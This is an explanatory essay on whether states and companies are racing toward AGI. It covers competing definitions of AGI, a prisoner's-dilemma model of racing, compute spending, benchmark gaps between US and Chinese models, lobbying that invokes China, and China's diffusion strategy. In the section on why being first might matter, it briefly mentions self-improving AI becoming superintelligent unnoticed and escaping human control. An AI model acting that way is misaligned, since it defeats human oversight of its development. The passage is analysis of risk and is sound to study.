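# Whether states and companies are racing toward artificial general intelligence, and what their spending shows

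## What counts as a race toward AGI, and what spending can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build one or both, and many politicians and AI executives describe the United States and China, or the companies within them, as racing to build them first. Others say that China has a different goal, that the only real race is among American companies, or that most of the spending responds to customer demand and would be much the same even if nobody were pursuing AGI.

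All of them can cite the same spending, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. What that spending can show depends on some definitions, and the first difficulty is defining AGI.

### What "first to AGI" could mean

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, notes that this wording leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means. For instance, it is unclear whether a system that cannot do plumbing would meet the definition.

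*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. It scores models using adapted psychological tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%, and their worst weakness was storing long-term memories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a more demanding definition, which requires AI to be at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

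AI systems would meet these definitions at different times, possibly years apart. A system with a poor memory might do most paid office work and still fail the ten-area test. A system that matched an ordinary graduate at everything would pass that test but fall far short of the most competent humans. So one company could come first by one definition and third by another. Using "human-level" instead doesn't help much, because people differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase therefore has no fixed reference point.

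This problem arose in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". At the same briefing, as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man tied his claim to a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists, and scores on a single test can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

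Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the early language models, which were barely articulate but general. On this view, generality is separate from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks today's systems still do not qualify. If Agüera y Arcas is right, the companies passed the AGI threshold several years ago and kept going, which suggests that they want something other than the threshold itself.

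Companies also have reasons to prefer one definition over another. Many definitions of AGI come from the firms that build the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that those firms tend to include their own models' best features in the definition.

The closest anyone came to a binding definition of AGI was in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, so both companies needed a firmer definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.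 Willison concludes that the clause is dead because OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026 that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Lawmakers have not clearly defined AGI either. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law, the U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to study the path to AGI and any pursuit of it by adversaries. The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence, but its definition includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI.

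There could still be a race, because people can compete hard for something they picture only vaguely, as long as they believe it exists and that it matters who gets it. The claim that states or companies want to be first to AGI is therefore a claim about their beliefs, and it needs evidence from their behaviour.

### Races, arms races and ordinary competition

An AGI race is a contest in which at least two actors want AGI, value reaching it first, and move faster because of each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition, under which an actor is racing only if the wish to get AGI sooner than others mainly drives its actions in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They add that a race needs a defined end state, and remark that "there is no GDP race". The end state they propose is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough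 for its holder to gain lasting dominance over all rivals. They did not think in 2025 that an AGI race was under way by this standard.

Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI has no finish line. He says that the best model changes almost monthly, that rivals copy each advance, and that even America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. This is a good argument against racing, but a weaker one against the claim that a race is happening, since a government can chase a permanent lead it has no chance of getting.

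Three other kinds of contest look similar from outside.

An arms race has no finish line. Each side tries to stay ahead of the other, or at least not fall behind, and Graylin identifies such a race by secrecy and denial. US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, fit this description. They also fit a race to AGI, because anyone who wants to get there first gains from slowing the others, so we cannot tell from the controls which race Washington thinks it is in.

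Companies can be commercial rivals without believing in AGI. They rush to release new models because customers switch to better or cheaper ones, and they watch each other closely.

In a contest over diffusion, competitors try to spread existing AI through companies, public services and machines rather than build more capable AI. Success means widespread use, and many countries can do well at once. Graylin thinks China is mostly competing in this way while the United States pursues superintelligence. That claim needs to be checked against Chinese budgets as well as app downloads.

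South Korea's AI action plan, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), includes a national superintelligence institute devoted to AGI and other leading-edge AI. The committee justifies the institute by citing intensifying competition over AGI, and the United States in particular. South Korea therefore wants AGI and is reacting to other countries, but it does not quite fit the definition of a racer, because its stated target is only to be among the world's top three in AI technology by 2030.

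### Four tests

The evidence for a race comes in four kinds: a stated goal, allocation, reaction and sacrifice.

Stated goals are the easiest evidence to find and to produce. Their weight depends on who states them, to whom, and whether they bind anyone. Executives who warn Congress about China may also be asking for lighter regulation or public money, and Graylin notes that AI companies and their investors are the most vocal believers in a decisive lead. Some statements are evidence against racing. OpenAI pledged in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Taken literally, a company that means this does not value being first for its own sake. But the charter gives outsiders no way to enforce the pledge, and OpenAI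 left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. The defence law is binding, but it requires the Pentagon to study and plan for AGI, not to build it. The committee must draw up a policy and a strategy for advanced AI, and a report on its findings is due by the end of January 2027.

Allocation means money spent on capability beyond what near-term sales justify. If a company spends heavily on training and experiments with no product in sight, customer demand is a poor explanation for the spending. But it is hard to judge how much spending sales justify, because a firm that expects its sales to triple will build ahead of them whether or not it is pursuing AGI. A large gap between spending and current revenue may therefore reflect only optimism about future sales.

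Reaction means that an actor moves faster when a rival advances. Two actors who speed up together may only be responding to the same thing, such as better chips, so the timing has to link the speed-up to the rival's advance. The actor's motive matters too. South Korea's government decided in September 2026 to fund a homegrown frontier model because, Financial News (2026) reported, global AI companies kept releasing very powerful models. That is a reaction, but a wish not to be left behind explains it as well as a wish to reach AGI first does.

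Sacrifice means giving up other goals for speed. The usual example is safety, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat a willingness to give up some safety for speed as part of racing. But a company can also skimp on safety testing just to win customers. Giving up profit for years, with no plausible way to earn it back from ordinary sales, would be harder to explain by commercial motives.

A convincing case would require evidence of all four in the same actor, and of their connection to AGI in particular, because reaction and sacrifice occur in any fierce market.

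### What the money buys

Most of the spending goes on compute, the computing power used to develop and run AI. Some chips are more powerful than others, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres is called capital expenditure. The largest spenders include the hyperscalers, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that own very large cloud data centres.

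Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. On a weekday afternoon, 70,000 of them are inference compute, running finished models to answer users' questions. The other 30,000 are research compute, which runs experiments, generates data and trains new models. At night, when users ask less, the company moves another 30,000 chips to training. Its capital expenditure is $5 billion in either case, so outsiders can't tell from that figure how the chips are split between inference and research. The company could also double its research compute next year by reassigning chips it already owns.

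Knowing how a company splits its compute between research and inference would help a lot, but it would not be enough to show whether the company is racing toward AGI. Some research compute goes into making an existing model cheaper to run, which is a product improvement. Some inference compute serves the company's own engineers, who use finished models to write the code for the next one. Rented chips also appear both as capital expenditure for the hyperscaler that owns them and as a running cost for the AI company that rents them, so adding the two figures counts the chips twice.

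So three amounts need to be distinguished. The largest is all AI spending, which includes hospital software and factory robots as well as chatbots. Spending on frontier AI is part of that. Spending aimed at AGI is, for the most part, a smaller amount within frontier spending. It is the money an actor would not spend, or would spend later, if it did not want AGI. Nobody can observe this last amount directly, so it has to be inferred using the four tests.

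South Korea's proposed AI budget is an example of this nesting. The science ministry proposed about 9.4 trillion won for AI in 2027, and Financial News reports that this includes 4.7 trillion won for frontier models. Financial News does not say how much of the 4.7 trillion is aimed at AGI, and the ministry may not know.

Budgets almost never have a line called "AGI". Governments budget by ministry and programme, companies report by type of asset and line of business, and spending on a goal with no agreed definition would be hard to audit. South Korea comes closest to an exception. Its 2026 budget plan put 10.1 trillion won into AI. *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI* (Asia Business Daily, 2025) lists a 60 billion won item that covers both "AGI readiness projects" and research centres for specialised AI, so the named AGI projects make up at most 0.6% of the total. Critics cited in *AI Budget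 Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (Asia Business Daily, 2025) said that plans for an AGI institute went ahead without a settled structure or funding requirement. An earlier government plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), proposed about 1 trillion won for long-term AGI research and listed it separately from the project to build a top language model. AGI spending therefore falls mostly, but not entirely, within frontier spending, because a government can also fund AGI research that takes a different approach from today's best models.

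The label may also mislead by leaving out spending that could contribute to AGI. The same 2026 budget plan included 2.08 trillion won for 15,000 advanced chips, about 35 times the item that mentions AGI. Under the action plan, the government intends to use its growing stock of chips both to train large models and to run services. If South Korea ever builds AGI, these chips will probably have mattered more than the projects labelled as AGI.

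A chip purchase, then, fits almost any story. An American company that buys 100,000 chips may be trying to keep its country ahead of China, to beat another American company to AGI, or to serve customers who are already waiting, and the invoice would look identical. What can separate these explanations is how the buyer divides the chips between research and inference, whether sales cover the cost, what a rival did just before the order, and what the buyer gave up to place it. The views to test against that evidence are these:

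- The United States and China are racing to AGI, each moving faster because it fears that the other will get there first.
- The race to AGI is real but runs among a few American companies, while China mainly pursues diffusion.
- Most of the money follows present and expected customers, and the pursuit of AGI explains little of it.

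## The view that the United States and China are racing to AGI

People who think the two countries are racing usually give only part of the argument. In full, and in its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. Someone may build AGI soon, perhaps within ten years.
2. The first country to have it may gain a decisive strategic advantage over all the others.
3. The American and Chinese governments both see this, and each knows that the other sees it.
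4. A country that holds back while its rival presses on may therefore lose for good.
5. So both governments will try to be first.

The argument is strong largely because it claims only that AGI may give one country a decisive advantage. A government that saw a one-in-ten chance of permanent domination by a rival would have good reason to spend heavily to prevent it. Critics therefore have to show that a decisive advantage is very unlikely, not just unlikely, or that racing is so dangerous that it leaves even the winner worse off.

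Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The table applies their numbers to the two countries, with the American payoff first. Higher numbers are better, but only their ranking matters.

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
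| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

The payoffs of 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back while the other side races assume that being first brings a decisive advantage. Suppose it brought only a temporary lead, and that hurrying added a serious risk of accidents. Racing alone might then be worth 2, and holding back while the other side raced might be worth 1. Each government would do better to hold back if its rival held back (3 against 2), but to race if its rival raced (2 against 1). Each would therefore do whatever it expected the other to do,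 and a mistaken guess could start a race that neither wanted.

### Who holds which part

The least disputed part of this view is that AGI may come soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since shortened quickly, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

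Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts nearly every part of this argument. His 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, predicts that AGI will take over AI research and produce superintelligence about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He thinks China is still competitive and fears that a Chinese victory could lead to a stable totalitarian world regime. In the part titled *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

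In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gave the president similar advice two months later in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo on winning the AGI competition with China.

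These are recommendations, though people often cite them as observations. A commission that urges Congress to start a Manhattan Project is implying that the government hasn't started one. Its advice shows that influential people wanted a race, but if anything it is evidence against Washington already being in one in 2024. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicts a race between the two countries without endorsing one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Aschenbrenner both predicts a race and recommends one. Predictions and recommendations are easy to confuse here because the case for racing usually depends on a prediction that the other side will race, and a government that follows the advice may make that prediction come true.

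Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends staying ahead more than reaching a finish line. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and deny adversaries the chips and equipment to do the same. The coalition would then use the threat of its military superiority and the offer of a share of AI's benefits to bring in other countries. Amodei thought even a temporary advantage would help. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead and argues that they have only a limited time to set the terms of the competition.

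Amodei has since called for slower frontier development. This is partly consistent with his earlier position, because a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to do safety work. Aschenbrenner also values each month of lead partly for this reason. But the same reasoning gives the leading country a motive to go faster now so that it can slow down later.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has also cited competition with China in arguing against some regulations, including limits on training AI with copyrighted material.

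### Why being first might matter

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined how AGI might change the balance between the two countries. He considers how either government could gain or lose power, and he doesn't assume that a country with AGI would automatically dominate. The country would need some way to turn AGI into dominance, most likely by using it for military purposes, for economic purposes, or to speed up AI research.

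Even without a single decisive weapon, AGI might give a country a military advantage by improving its drones, code-breaking and weapons factories all at once. OpenAI, in a paper on international security, suggests the early Cold War as the closest parallel to AI, because many powerful technologies arrived together then. The paper also gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers designed it for merchant ships, but it also let European navies reach countries that had previously been safe from them.

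In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND models economic competition between a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they own. Better AI leads to wider use, which yields experience that improves the AI further, and the profits pay for more chips. The follower imitates the leader and invests to catch up. In simulations across thousands of combinations of assumptions, either the follower catches up or a modest early lead compounds into extreme economic dominance.

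A one-variable simplification shows why there is so little middle ground. Let $g$ be the size of the lead, $f$ the rate at which a lead feeds on itself, and $c$ the rate at which imitation erodes it. Then

$$g(t) = g_0 \, e^{(f-c)t}$$

The lead halves about every 17 months if $c$ exceeds $f$ by 0.5 a year, and doubles in about the same time if $f$ exceeds $c$ by that amount. Over time, the starting lead $g_0$ matters much less than which rate is higher, and nobody has good measurements of either rate for AGI. Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by intervening early, while the gap is small, which would push a worried government to act before it knew which rate was higher. The full model assumes that AGI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, so it probably makes dominance look easier to achieve than it would be.

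In Sytsma's model, self-improving AI is sufficient but not necessary for dominance. It is still the mechanism that most worries people who want to race, because it might work fastest. A CNAS (2025) commentary describes how systems that modify their own algorithms and architectures could become superintelligent before anyone noticed. They could give their designer enormous power or escape human control entirely.

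### How long leads last

The best evidence on how long leads last comes from comparing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so the gap between open and closed models roughly indicates the gap between the two countries.

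*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag in days, counting from the first day a public closed model scored at least as high on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights a month before, and by this method the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

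Other comparisons use different measures. Epoch AI, a research group, averages many benchmarks into an index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on hacking, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

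| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Combined index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined index, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
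| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

China is somewhere between three and ten months behind the United States, and the gap shows no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and has stayed about the same since. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on Epoch's general index widened slightly between October 2025 and the spring of 2026.

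The estimates differ partly because their methods differ. Raschka measures an open model's lag from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. This puts Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, only 71 days behind, because OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier. The method doesn't require Llama to have matched GPT-4o's score. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that open models did not match GPT-4o until December 2024, seven months after its release. An open model that beats every closed model except the newest one will therefore seem close behind under Raschka's method, even if the newest one is far ahead.

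The gap between open and closed models is also an imperfect measure of the gap between countries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi, but this does not mean that America trails China. Epoch's data from spring 2026 give no sign that China's closed models were much better than its open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 152, a difference within the margin of error. Both countries may have stronger unreleased models. As Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score in private well before the public sees it, and a government worried about decisive advantage would care most about those private models.

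Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Developers of open models may have tuned them to familiar tests or trained them on the questions, which would explain the difference between public and private questions in the LessWrong post. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as building data tools and drafting short reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

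A model's score also doesn't show how many copies of it a country can run. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in a later issue of the same newsletter. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run its models on perhaps seven times as much computing power.

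### Whether a short lead could be decisive

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AGI would be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its warheads make it quite safe from invasion. He argues that if America's wealth and conventional strength can't overcome that deterrent, more wealth and strength from AGI won't either.

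A country with AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or with a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads almost simultaneously. Nobody could rehearse the operation, thousands of steps would have to go right, and the defender could make it harder with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by boat, and Fearon notes that smugglers already get huge volumes of drugs past determined governments.

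Fearon allows for smaller gains, such as better targeting that could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, although he regards mind control on a large scale as fanciful. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly argues that AGI would bring military advantages, but that they are uncertain and easy to overstate.

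This is a strong case against conquest, but Sytsma's kind of dominance doesn't require conquest. A country could keep its territory and warheads while its rival came to control most of the world economy. Fearon's argument also applies less to countries without nuclear weapons.

People who favour racing also reply that a lead of a few months could become very large if AI speeds up research. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. At ten times the ordinary pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a lead of about five months would equal the four years in which only America had nuclear weapons.

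The calculation is right, but it omits the time the leader would need to use its advantage. If the follower goes through the same acceleration three months later, the leader has only three months to turn designs into factories, factories into weapons, and weapons into something its armed forces could use. Fearon thinks these steps would remain slow, because they depend on thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. The lead would last longer if the follower could not accelerate as much, and China's smaller share of computing power makes that plausible. Spying would shorten the lead, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect it to make any advantage short-lived.

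A lead like today's would be decisive only if AI research sped up enormously, the follower could neither copy the results nor keep pace, and the leader could build things nearly as fast as its AI could design them. That combination looks unlikely, but a cautious government could not ignore it.

Even if Fearon is right, governments that disagree with him could still race. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and a president who thought China was months away from disarming the United States might even attack first. There is much more evidence in Washington than in Beijing of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. This idea has influenced US policy debate for years, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!",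 without saying what winning would mean. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds Chinese policymakers more interested in efficient models, adoption and robotics, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

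## The views that the race is among American companies, or that the money follows customers

If Beijing isn't trying to reach AGI first, the American companies that talk about racing China may be racing one another instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, has argued this in several works since 2025. Other writers doubt that the pursuit of AGI explains much of the spending anywhere. They compare AI to electricity and think companies build data centres because customers pay for the services they provide.

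People often group these two views together because, under both, the US and China are not racing to AGI. But Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks American companies are racing to AGI.

### A race among American companies

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts how people describe AI competition in the West and in China. He finds that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the race story. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a US–China contest for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

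In September 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing each other to AGI, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". In their account, most of Beijing's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

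Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that American companies are racing each other to AGI and that they use China to justify the race. Most of his published evidence concerns the second claim.

### How companies have used the China argument

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies and investors have invoked a race with China to lobby for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One co-author retold much of this history in Transformer, drawing on advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and campaign spending.

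In 2017, China's government announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate in 2018 after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors that had different rules. Companies now make the same argument about AGI. Zuckerberg was talking about a narrow technology, so companies evidently cite Chinese competition to argue against restrictions even when AGI isn't at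 stake.

Military suppliers made the argument too. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He also said that the country that integrated new technology fastest would win in war, which is closer to a race to adopt technology than a race to AGI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, which made similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

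SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required AI companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website to urge Californians to contact their legislators. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements on Facebook and television about the AI race with China. Its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. Supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws also warned, in advertisements quoted by Lawfare, that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

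When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster data centre construction and more use of AI by government. Later that year Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies it thinks would help China gain the advantage in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the general rule in Washington as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

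Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends export controls as essential to winning. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that would like to buy them.

### Interested speakers can be right

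This is good evidence that warning about China is useful to companies, but much weaker evidence that the warnings are false. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in telling senators that Chinese companies would become serious competitors, but they did become serious competitors. By 2026, Alibaba's free Qwen models had overtaken Meta's Llama models in popularity, according to congressional testimony by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. Another Lawfare article describes how executives use China to resist regulation and antitrust action, but it also says that some security arguments for restricting exports and investment are justifiable.

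Altman's reported claim about a Manhattan Project has held up less well, because it was specific enough to check. Eight years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that there were still no signs of major Chinese investment in such a project.

Some people who promoted the race story also had little commercial interest in it. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to officials from research organisations, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. They worried that AGI might come soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it. The controls restricted what Nvidia could sell, and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted strengthening them. The race story's most important result was a policy that much of the industry disliked, which would be strange if the story were only a sales pitch.

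The critics also have connections. Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, funded two of the organisations that the article describes as shaping Biden's policy. The article discloses this connection, which does not refute it, just as Meta's share price did not refute Zuckerberg's testimony.

It is also unclear how much persuading lawmakers needed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing from that May at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Years of lobbying may have persuaded both parties, but they also had other reasons to distrust China, and Altman may have told senators what they already believed.

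The bigger problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is that the lobbying evidence hardly shows whether American companies are racing each other to AGI. A company that cared only about market share would also want fewer rules, cheaper electricity and government contracts, and would mention China to get them. How companies allocate resources and react to each other would be more direct evidence.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the leading frontier companies are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars into achieving AGI. But much of that money buys chips that also serve customers, so anyone who counts all of it as spending on AGI is assuming that customer demand doesn't explain it.

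### China's several races

Ó hÉigeartaigh's view also needs an account of what China is doing instead, and Kyle Chan gives the most concrete one. He testified in April 2026 to a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers' goal is to use AI to improve many industries and services, not to reach AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes competition over efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

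Efficiency means getting more performance out of fewer chips. Many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text, so a very large model can be fairly cheap to run. Chinese companies also store parameters less precisely. A parameter stored in 4 bits takes a quarter of the memory of one stored in 16, usually with some loss of quality. Moonshot AI builds this reduction into training instead of compressing the model afterwards. DeepSeek has reduced the computation needed for attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of a text to each other. Some companies also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies have reported large distillation campaigns by Chinese rivals, but Chan thinks these explain only part of China's progress.

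Most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models to win adoption, and sell services around them. Developers have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on the Chinese model Qwen, which Airbnb's head, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap". American companies still earn far more from their models directly, because most of their best ones are closed and customers have to pay for access.

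Physical integration covers cars, phones, drones and robots. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China has an advantage here because it already makes the batteries, sensors and motors, and can produce them cheaply in large numbers. But Chan notes that the American companies Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the leaders in self-driving technology.

Efficiency is probably not a separate race. Chan himself says that Chinese labs turned to these methods to keep pace with American ones, and "largely out of necessity". A company that wanted AGI but had few chips would also use mixture-of-experts designs and 4-bit parameters. Work on robots may also be aimed at AGI. Transformer reports that several prominent Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for AGI research, believe that AGI has to be able to interact with the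 physical world. Adoption is the clearest sign of a different goal, although the income from it could pay for frontier research.

China may have chosen diffusion, or it may have settled for it because it lacks chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese labs with these shortages, and that diffusion suits the country's industrial base. If she is right, it is hard to tell how much the shortages account for the choice.

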